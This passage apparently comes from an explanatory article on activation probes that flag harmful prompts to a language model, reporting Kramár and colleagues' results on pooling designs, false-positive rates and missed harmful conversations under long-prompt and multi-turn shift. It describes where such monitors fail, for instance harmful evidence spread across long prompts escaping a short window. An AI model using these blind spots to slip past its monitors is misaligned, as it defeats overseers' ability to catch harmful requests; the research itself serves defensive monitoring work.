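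This is a much larger gain than any architecture achieved on new photographs. The designers knew how the inputs would change, so they could allow for the fact that harmless text elsewhere in a prompt does not make a request safe. The test also suits the solution, because Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by adding code to short ones. These prompts are a synthetic imitation of the natural shift. In real long prompts, the evidence may be spread over many passages, and a ten-token window could miss it.

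Some forms of maximum flagged too many harmless prompts. An attention probe that was trained as usual and switched to the maximum only in use missed no long harmful prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Another version, which added together 20 separate maxima, flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

Pooling helped less with conversations, where the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad robustness requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. All the probes in the main comparison were trained on some multi-turn data, so the comparison does not show how much those examples helped. Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were harmful conversations, which leaves room for improvement. Training on long examples reduced the share of harmful conversations that the attention probe missed from 35.9% to 29.3%, a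 far smaller gain than on long prompts.

On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe matched the best of the new designs, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. As with Adam's ε, tests on unshifted data alone would not have shown which choice was more robust.
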